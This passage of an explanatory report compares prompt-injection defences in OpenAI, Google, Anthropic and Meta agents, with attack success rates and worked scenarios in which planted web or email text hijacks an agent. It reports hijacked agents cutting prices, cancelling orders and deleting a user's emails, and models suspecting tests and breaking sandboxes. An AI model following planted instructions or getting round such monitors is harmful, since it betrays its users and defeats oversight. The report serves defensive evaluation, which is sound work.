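| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

The improvement is large, and the scores across the row are comparable because OpenAI reports them for the same test. However, OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and Sol still failed 9% of the stronger set.

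In August 2026, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red, which searches for new attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. It also reports that indirect attacks, in which the hostile instruction arrives through a tool (for example, in an email, web page or file), succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

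The indirect rate matters most to people who use a browser agent, since they have little reason to attack their own agent. The differences between the three models are less informative, because Luna did best against GPT-Red's indirect attacks but worst on the search and function-calling test, where it resisted 89.7% of attacks.

The 3.77% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and GPT-Red controlled only one message in each attempt. An attacker could send many emails, and if attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one success about 32% of the time. However, OpenAI presents these as results for the models, so confirmations or Safe Url might stop some of the attacks that succeeded against them.

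GPT-Red also succeeded against a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. TechRepublic reports that, under attack, the agent cut its prices, priced an item worth over $100 at 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

Three days after adding these results, OpenAI released an updated Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports that the new version resists every connector attack. This has little bearing on browser agents, because ChatGPT Work kept the July models and OpenAI gave no search or browsing score for the update.

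GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, followed in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The earlier figure matches Sol's failure rate of 3.77%, and the new one implies a failure rate of 0.21%, about one-eighteenth as high.

OpenAI also dropped the connector and search tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. That was clearly true of the connector test, but Sol scored only 91.0% on the search test in July, and OpenAI didn't publish Astra's score.

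An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found a smaller improvement, roughly threefold. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its prompt-injection arena, covering coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

The different ways of counting probably don't account for the whole gap between 18-fold and threefold. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's own rates would give an attacker at least one success in 15 attempts 44% of the time against Sol and 3% against Astra, still a 14-fold improvement. A likely explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Astra improved most against GPT-Red's style of attack. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI checked for this problem by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes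 no such check for prompt injection.

Gray Swan's 8.5% is therefore probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but it covers more than the browser. OpenAI calls the tested version of Astra a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" without specifying the safeguards, so the rate may also reflect protections outside the model.

### Testing an agent that works unattended

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can follow up on work by email or text message. Dots often read new messages when the user isn't watching, so OpenAI ran further injection tests on the agent in its product software.

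In the first test, OpenAI gave a dot 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. GPT-Red had written 166 of the 500 as attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks across all runs succeeded. In the second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email after seeing how the dot had responded. None of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

If all 16,600 attacks were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.02%. But emails in the same run share a context, and a dot that has recognised one attack may be more suspicious of the next. If only the 100 runs are independent, seeing no successes is compatible with an attack succeeding in up to 3% of runs. The second test partly addresses this concern, because the dot faced each version of the email without having seen the earlier ones.

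Human testers found that Dots resisted hidden instructions and attacks through attachments, but early testing revealed weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some scenarios. It acknowledges that it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, and argues that exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. It doesn't say how many of the testers' attacks succeeded.

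The automated attacker found far more failures in GPT-5.1 than people did. With dots, however, people found weaknesses that GPT-Red's email tests missed, perhaps because the people also tried calendars, shopping and other business tasks. Finding no failures with one attacker on one surface doesn't rule out failures elsewhere.

### What remains of the products and their figures

As of October 2026, ChatGPT Work has replaced Operator and ChatGPT agent. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* gives 9 August 2026 as the target date for ending Atlas. OpenAI had found it harder to persuade people to switch browsers than to add features to the ones they already used.

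Atlas's functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026). The agents can work in ChatGPT's cloud browser. That browser runs on OpenAI's servers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, much as Operator's did.

Newer results show more resistance to prompt injection than the launch figures did, but they don't confirm those figures. OpenAI hasn't published a test of ChatGPT agent and Astra on the same attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from different tests.

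The figures for Operator's prompt injection monitor are still unconfirmed. OpenAI published prompt injection results for GPT-5.6 and Astra but gave no recall or false-alarm rate for any monitor that scans for these attacks. It continued to test the monitors that detect biological misuse, and for Astra it reports how the two tiers perform together, which it had not done for ChatGPT agent.

There is newer evidence on confirmations. At Operator's launch, OpenAI said that they cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. For Astra, OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The figures are rates of unintended outcomes:

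| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut unintended outcomes by 57% for Sol and 12% for Astra. Neither result disproves the earlier 90% figure, because these tasks were deliberately difficult and OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. The benefit varied with the model and the type of harm. The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but made no measurable difference to Astra's leaks of private data. An agent can easily recognise a purchase as a moment to ask the user, but a message that discloses too much can look like a normal part of the task.

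## How do Google and Anthropic guard their browser agents?

Google's and Anthropic's browser agents work inside the user's own Chrome, so they put signed-in accounts at risk just as Atlas's agent mode did. Google's main description of its guard stack covers the design in detail but includes no test results. Anthropic has published attack success rates since its first pilot, so readers can check how well its earlier safeguards worked against later attacks.

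### Chrome's action checker and site limits

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes Google's defences for the feature that Google Cloud calls auto browse. A Gemini model called the planner reads web pages and chooses the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and instructs it to put the user's instructions above anything on the page, but Parker considers any model that reads untrusted text inherently vulnerable. Much of the stack therefore limits what a hijacked planner can do.

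The main check is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model. Before Chrome carries out an action the planner has proposed, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not raw page content, so planted text can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

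Google also limits which sites the agent can use. Browsers already separate websites by origin (roughly, the site's address), so that code on one site can't read data from another. An agent that reads from one site and types into another could undo that separation. Google's design therefore keeps two lists for each session:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may read.
- Read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

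A gating function, which is also shielded from web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. Chrome withholds everything else, including adverts that unrelated sites have embedded in a permitted page. The first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it may not have restricted reading as tightly as the full design. A web address written by the planner could carry private data to an attacker, so Chrome has a fixed rule that allows only known, public addresses.

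While the planner works, a classifier scans each page for prompt injection. If it finds content that deliberately targets the model, Chrome won't take actions based on that content. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with Google's password manager. The model never has direct access to the passwords. Both confirmation rules should work even if an attacker has misled the planner. The safeguard for purchases and messages sounds less certain, because Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before them.

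Google tests the stack with automated attackers that build hostile websites, and its engineers judge each change by the attack success rate. Parker doesn't publish that rate, or the detection and false-alarm rates for the classifier and the critic. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach, but without these figures they can assess whether the design makes sense but not how often it fails.

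### Anthropic's permissions and classifiers

Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, users could grant or revoke access to each website, and Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from websites offering financial services, adult content or pirated material. It had also begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

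Anthropic has since loosened some of these rules and tightened others. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still lists adult and piracy sites as blocked, but Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now prohibits purchases in every mode. It also prohibits creating accounts, permanently deleting files or messages, giving investment advice and following instructions found in web content. The guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces these prohibitions, but some probably depend on the model's own behaviour, since a simple software rule could hardly detect the last two.

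The guide describes three approval modes:

| Mode | Who checks an ordinary action |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user |
| Automatically approve | A classifier, which can block the action or ask the user |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody |

In every mode, Claude must still ask before it enters potentially sensitive information into a page, grants an authorisation or changes permission settings.

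Anthropic uses two automated checks. In the first, classifiers that Anthropic calls probes scan what Claude reads, and when one detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that in the second, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request just before the action runs, and blocks it if the two don't match. Auto mode in Claude Code uses the same mechanism.

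### A shopping task with planted instructions

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a black T-shirt for under $30 and put it in the basket. A customer review on the shop's page contains planted instructions to open the user's email and copy a private message into a form on a stranger's website.

Chrome's site limits wouldn't hide the review, because it is on the shop's own page. The injection classifier is the first guard that could stop the attack. If it misses the review, the planner's training may still lead it to ignore the instructions. If the planner follows them, it has to open the user's email, and Chrome first checks whether an email site is relevant to buying a T-shirt. The stranger's website would have to pass the same check, and the critic would vet each click along the way.

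The attacker would need several mistakes in a row, but those mistakes might not be independent. The model that vets new sites is a variant of the critic, so the two could miss the same attacks. If the user had asked the agent to apply a discount code from their inbox, Chrome would have good reason to allow the email site, and the check on the stranger's website would matter much more.

In Claude in Chrome, a probe scans the page and may warn Claude about the review. If Claude follows the review's instructions anyway, the action classifier in automatic mode should detect that opening an inbox is unrelated to T-shirts. In manual mode, the user would receive an approval request that ought to look strange, unless they had already given Claude standing permission for their email site. If approvals are skipped, nothing would stop Claude from opening the inbox, but copying the message into the form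 should still trigger a permission request if Claude recognises the message as sensitive.

A subtler review might steer the agent towards a $90 shirt from the same shop. The site limits can't help because the agent would never leave the site. Adding a shirt to the basket is what the user asked for, so Google's critic could reject the action only if the metadata included the price, and Parker doesn't say whether it does. The last safeguard in both products would be the user, who would have to notice the price at the checkout. Chrome's agent should ask for permission to pay or hand over the final step, while Claude isn't allowed to make the purchase.

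### What the checker gains and loses without the page

Google's critic can't read the review, so words that mislead the planner can't mislead the critic in the same way. The two models' errors should therefore overlap less than if both read the page, which makes the second check more valuable. The critic's task is also simpler than the planner's, since it only approves or rejects proposed actions. But a hijacked planner may still propose a harmful action that looks ordinary from the metadata.

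This design leaves the checker with little context. A button labelled "Continue" might start a monthly subscription, and a checker that sees only that the agent is about to click a button on the shop's site couldn't detect this. It could also reject a legitimate step, such as moving to the website of a payment company whose name has no obvious connection to the shop. Google partly makes up for this with the injection classifier, which does read the page, and by asking the user to confirm before payment.

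Unlike Google's, Anthropic's automated check can see the latest screenshot, so it may be able to read the terms beside the "Continue" button or detect the $90 price. However, an attacker who can put text on the page can also show it to the checker. The browser version therefore has less shielding than Claude Code's approver, even though Anthropic describes the mechanism as the same. The design also reduces privacy, since Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot in its record of the check.

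Neither choice is clearly better. The metadata should usually be enough to catch attacks that send the agent to an unrelated site, so shielding the checker from the page seems clearly worthwhile for those. To catch attacks that stay within the task, the checker needs to know what is on the page. Testing one checker with and without the screenshot would help show which is better, but neither company reports such a test.

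### How Anthropic's figures changed

Anthropic's pilot tests covered 123 cases across 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack before the safeguards were added, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic ran all the tests in an autonomous mode in which Claude asked for few confirmations, so a user who carefully approved each step might have been safer.

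Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be sensible to release such an agent without complete protection. Every test case was an attack, so the rate measures how often attacks succeeded, not how many web pages would hijack the agent. But an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents, and at anything near that rate it would hijack many of them. Anthropic also thought the extension wasn't ready for general release.

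Anthropic also reported that the safeguards cut the attack success rate on a "challenge" set from 35.7% to zero. The set covered only four types of browser-specific attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards stop other attacks.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The table below compares attack success rates from that test, the pilot, and a later test on attacks from professional red-teamers.

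| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% (launch version), 1.4% (improved version) |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 version) |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (2026 version) |

The pilot's safeguards had cut successful attacks by more than half. Against the adaptive attacker, the launch safeguards cut them by less than a quarter on each of the four models tested, and by only 5% on Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards cut them by at least 80% on every model. Anthropic still regarded a success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. At a rate of 1.4%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

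The November safeguards had reduced Opus 4.5's rate by 83% in the earlier test, but reduced it by only 5% against the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic had also changed its grading and the model's settings since November, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference. Still, this was the second time in a row that safeguards that worked well on one set of attacks did little against the next.

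This is a reason to be cautious about the latest result. With the 2026 safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low-severity. These safeguards may hold up better than the earlier ones because they include the action classifier, which can block a mismatched action even if the probes miss the hostile text. But Anthropic doesn't report results for the probes and the classifier separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. Anthropic also adds successful attacks to the library it uses to train its models and safeguards, and it doesn't say whether it excluded this test's attacks from that library.

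The model's own resistance to attacks may be the better evidence of progress. Opus 5 without safeguards was far more resistant to the red-teamers' attacks than Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025, but the comparison counts only attacks that reached the model, and Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of them. Anthropic has retired its original test because Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 resisted every attack in it, even without the probes and classifiers.

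A single model can also have several published attack success rates. For Opus 4.8 with safeguards, Anthropic's safety page gives a rate below 0.08% on an internal test that combines known techniques, compared with 0.5% in its browser test. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios, if each one counts as an independent trial.

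Opus 5 also improved on an outside test. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general prompt-injection test was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan measured 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, also after 15 attempts, but the set of attacks may have been different, so these figures don't reliably rank the two companies' models.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model that Anthropic evaluated, and resistance to hostile web pages doesn't help when the user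 is the attacker.

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be on a real shopping site.

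### Automated checks become the default

Anthropic is meanwhile giving its automated checks more responsibility. On 22 October 2026, it updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. The change applies to the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will receive an email before it reaches their organisations.

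This changes little for many Chrome extension users, because automatic approval is already the default in the extension's newer side panel. Elsewhere, users who never chose a mode will see fewer approval requests, because a classifier will review actions in their place. Anthropic commissioned an outside prompt-injection test of auto mode, but the testers used their own browser tools and left out the safeguards built into the Chrome extension. The test therefore doesn't confirm the 0% that Anthropic reports for the extension.

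## What do LlamaFirewall's three scanners check, and do their results carry over?

Meta released its guards as open-source software in April 2025, so any developer can add them to an agent and any researcher can test each one separately. Outsiders can test Google's and Anthropic's guards only through the browser agents they are built into. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's framework, which has three scanners. PromptGuard 2 looks for hostile text in what the agent reads, AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's goal, and CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. Developers decide which scanners run and what happens after an alarm. They can also add simple scanners by writing a text pattern or a prompt.

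### What each scanner checks

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores how closely text resembles an explicit jailbreak or injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. Meta offers versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On a data-centre chip, the larger version checks a few hundred words in about 92 milliseconds and the smaller one in about 19.

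Meta designed the previous PromptGuard to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal. It raised too many false alarms because the text alone doesn't show what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited the new version to explicit attack techniques and trained it on a larger, more varied mix of harmless and malicious text. Meta also changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on harmless text unlike the training data.

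Developers choose the score at which PromptGuard 2 raises an alarm, and Meta reports its recall, the share of attacks it catches, at the threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless prompts. On a private set of English jailbreaks, recall was 97.5% for the larger version, 88.7% for the smaller one and 21.2% for the old PromptGuard. The old model nevertheless had a slightly higher AUC than the larger new one (0.987 against 0.98). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a false-alarm rate that users would tolerate.

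AlignmentCheck uses a prompt with a few worked examples to have a general language model, with no special training, check each of the agent's steps. The model receives the user's request, a record of the earlier steps and the agent's latest action, including any reasoning the agent wrote. It judges whether the action serves the request. The prompt's instructions are to flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request, and to let doubtful cases pass.

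Like Google's critic, AlignmentCheck doesn't receive web pages or emails directly. But it reads the agent's reasoning, which Claude Code's auto mode withholds from its approver. Meta argues that agents often write down why they are doing something, including that a website told them to. The agent might also repeat the hostile text in its reasoning, so Meta suggests running PromptGuard 2 over AlignmentCheck's input first.

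AlignmentCheck can flag an agent's actions even when the agent doesn't write out its reasoning. In one example from Meta's tests, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened one of the sites, then a site the user had never mentioned. Its messages contained only tool calls, but AlignmentCheck flagged the second visit because the address was unrelated to the request.

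CodeShield checks generated code, without running it, against fixed rules that cover more than 50 types of security weakness. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and anything suspicious goes to a more thorough scan that takes about 300 milliseconds.

### A travel agent reads a poisoned page

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that plans a budget beach holiday. An attacker has planted hidden instructions on a travel review site, telling the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server.

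PromptGuard 2 scans the page first. If it detects the instructions, LlamaFirewall discards the page before the agent reads it. If it misses them, the agent may start summarising the chat. AlignmentCheck should then detect that summarising the chat has nothing to do with planning a holiday, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it contacts the attacker's server. CodeShield isn't involved because the agent isn't writing code.

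This attack is easy for AlignmentCheck to detect because the attacker's goal is so far from the user's. If the planted text instead steered the agent towards an overpriced hotel, the agent would still be booking a hotel for a beach holiday. Under AlignmentCheck's prompt, an action related to the request should pass even if it isn't directly aligned with it, so the booking would probably go ahead.

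### The AgentDojo experiment

Meta's best-known result comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark released in 2024. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It measures whether an agent completes the user's task and whether instructions planted in its tool results make it carry out an attacker's task.

For this experiment, Meta ran the scanners over published records of ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, instead of running any agents itself. Each model had attempted the tasks once without an attack and once under the same fixed style of attack. When a scanner raised an alarm, Meta counted a successful attack as stopped and a task completed without an attack as failed.

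| Scanners | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (run by Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together cut successful attacks by 90%, and AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the reduction. On its own, PromptGuard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. An attack that evaded one scanner was therefore more likely to evade the other. If their misses had been independent, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded instead of 1.75%.

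With LlamaFirewall running, the agents failed to complete about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed, nearly all because of AlignmentCheck. Meta calls this a modest drop. The loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles bank transfers, but an agent that is rarely attacked would still incur it every day. The loss could be smaller in a product that let the user dismiss a false alarm and continue.

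Meta also tested AlignmentCheck on its own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios in simulated phone apps. Using Llama 4 Maverick, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attempts to hijack the agent and falsely flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. The 83% reduction in attack success that Meta reports on AgentDojo counts only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the two results don't confirm each other.

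AlignmentCheck judges every step, which may explain how a 2.5% false-alarm rate could lead to the loss of nearly 10% of completed tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps on average. If AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 2.5% of steps independently, about 8.5% of such tasks would have at least one false alarm. For a task with 100 steps, the figure would be 92%. This is only a rough explanation, because real false alarms probably cluster and Meta doesn't give a rate per step on AgentDojo. Still, it suggests that AlignmentCheck would be much more disruptive on long tasks than on AgentDojo's short ones.

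### Old attacks on old models

The 1.75% is an average for ten older models facing one style of attack, and the rate without scanners varies widely by model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o mini, 6.9% against GPT-5.4 mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successes against two current models on the banking tasks, but with only 20 attempts per model, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

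If a model already resists 99.7% of the attacks, the two scanners could stop at most three more in every thousand, so a 90% reduction in successful attacks adds little protection. The scanners might still reduce the number of tasks the agent completes by a tenth. *aiAuthZ* found a similar trade-off with a different guard, which lowered task completion from 100% to 80% when there were no successful attacks left to prevent.

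Tests by Gray Swan, and by OpenAI using GPT-Red, found that stronger attacks still work on current models. Extra scanners could help against these attacks, but Meta's result doesn't show how its scanners would perform against an attacker who adapts, because AgentDojo's attacks don't change in response to a defence. Meta also warns that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

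Replaying old records also leaves out what happens after an alarm. Meta counted an attack as stopped if an alarm came at any point, so an alarm raised after the agent had sent the money could count. A replay also can't show whether an agent would finish the task another way after losing a page. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which also replays AgentDojo records, cautions that completion rates estimated this way are a different kind of measurement from completion rates for live agents.

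### PromptGuard 2 on unfamiliar data

PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a test that nobody outside Meta can repeat, because the test set is private. Researchers have since tested the classifier on public data.

Fomin (2026) explains in *When Benchmarks Lie* why the choice of data matters. Suppose a detector learns what harmless text looks like from company emails and what attacks look like from a collection of jailbreaks. It may learn to tell the two sources apart without learning what makes a text an attack, and it will still score well if the test examples come from the same sources.

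To measure the effect, Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUC was 0.996 when the test samples came from the same datasets as the training samples. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

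These losses are for Fomin's own classifiers, so they don't show how much PromptGuard 2 loses on new data. Meta also built its private test from datasets it hadn't used for training, which avoids the simplest version of the problem. But PromptGuard 2 still did much worse on Fomin's collection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it caught 48.5% of jailbreaks, 37.3% of indirect injections (instructions planted in outside content), and every attempt to extract a secret password. The stricter false-alarm rate explains some of the gap from 97.5%, but probably not all of it.

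PromptGuard 2 has low recall at such a strict setting, but it still caught more indirect injections than Fomin's classifier when the paper compared them at the same false-alarm rate. Fomin claims the reverse in the introduction. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, Fomin's classifier caught only 20.5% of indirect injections and 20.4% of jailbreaks. It caught more indirect injections than PromptGuard 2 only at thresholds where it raised many more false alarms.

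Fomin's samples include many chat prompts, whereas an agent's guard mostly checks the results of tool calls, such as lists of transactions or calendar entries. Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on such results in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, without a language model, to produce results known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and compared the new results with the clean ones to see which had changed.

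The two agent benchmarks were AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and coding questions with planted instructions. The table shows recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for PromptGuard 2 and the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
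| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Liu's AgentDojo result is broadly consistent with Meta's, though the two figures measure different things. Liu's 69.4% is the share of altered tool results that PromptGuard 2 flagged, while Meta's 57% is the share of successful attacks it stopped. On BIPIA, however, the larger version's recall fell to 10.4%, below the smaller version's. Many of BIPIA's planted instructions ask for an unrelated but harmless task, or for a change in how the model answers. Nearly every detector had trouble with the unrelated tasks, which may look less like attacks than an order to send money does.

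PromptGuard 2's low false-alarm rate held up much better. At its default threshold, the larger version flagged 0.6% of harmless results on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench, and the smaller version flagged none on either. Some other detectors raised too many false alarms to be usable. The second version of ProtectAI's detector, for example, would have interrupted 69% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Meta's decision to narrow PromptGuard's scope seems to have worked.

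Liu argues that a detector works best on text in the same form as its training data. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on tool results with planted instructions, though Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked. This fits the argument, but few of the detectors' makers publish enough about their training data to test it widely. Liu used fixed attacks, so an attacker who knew which detector an agent used would probably get past it more often than these figures suggest.

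### PromptGuard 2 around a live agent

Li and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 on working agents. Their benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands, which are combined with attacks to make 560 test cases. All 60 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in, so a guard can't succeed by discarding every instruction the agent finds.

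| Agent's model | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, PromptGuard 2 | Tasks completed under attack, no guard | Tasks completed under attack, PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 27.2% | 55.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 14.5% | 57.0% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 8.2% | 55.4% | 27.7% |

PromptGuard 2 cut successful attacks by about 30% for each of these models, roughly half the reduction Meta reported on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it lowered the attack success rate by 11 percentage points but also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 35 points, a loss of about three completed tasks for every attack prevented.

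The loss comes mainly from the software discarding the whole tool result after an alarm. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks with PromptGuard 2 and 53% without it. With only 60 tasks, that improvement is probably due to chance, but it is further evidence that false alarms are rare.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt an agent could succeed even if PromptGuard 2 catches the planted text every time, because the agent still loses the page that contained it. Meta's AgentDojo experiment didn't measure this loss, since it counted completed tasks only in runs without an attack. Removing just the suspicious passage would preserve more of the page, but the software would have to identify exactly where the attack begins and ends.

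Other filters did worse. With PIGuard, a competing detector that Li and two co-authors had helped create, GPT-4o completed under 2% of tasks under attack. The team concentrated on somewhat older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the same style of attack. The results are therefore better evidence about the guards than about how often a current agent would fail.

### AlignmentCheck depends on the model that runs it

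None of Fomin, Liu, or Li and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, so the evidence for the scanner that did most to lower the attack success rate to 1.75% comes from Meta. Li and colleagues' tasks would be a hard test for it, because an agent may need to log in or fetch a code from the user's email when a checkout page requires it. AlignmentCheck isn't given that page, so it could flag a necessary step as a hijacking.

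AlignmentCheck's results in Meta's tests vary greatly with the model that runs its prompt. With Llama 4 Maverick or Llama 3.3 70B, it detected over 80% of hijackings on Meta's benchmark, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. On AgentDojo, much smaller models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B also stopped many attacks, but flagged so many harmless runs that the agents completed far fewer tasks.

One of Meta's examples suggests that a weak model can flag an attack for the wrong reason. The agent abandoned a shopping task and began listing the user's saved apartments. All six Llama models that Meta tried flagged this, and the reason in five of the outputs was that apartments had nothing to do with the shopping. The output of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, instead cited the agent's search for product codes, which was a legitimate part of the task, so the model might well have flagged the agent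 without any attack.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Fomin tested four prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B to spot hostile text, and its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with 93% recall also flagged 18.9% of harmless text. These figures don't apply directly to AlignmentCheck, which judges an agent's actions instead of the hostile text, but they are a good reason for retesting AlignmentCheck after changing the model or the prompt.

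A capable model also makes AlignmentCheck slow and expensive, because each step the agent takes requires another call to a large model. In the example of the agent visiting websites, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. Meta recommends the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions. It was exploring whether to run the check only at risky moments and whether a smaller model could be trained to do it.

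### How much insecure code gets past CodeShield

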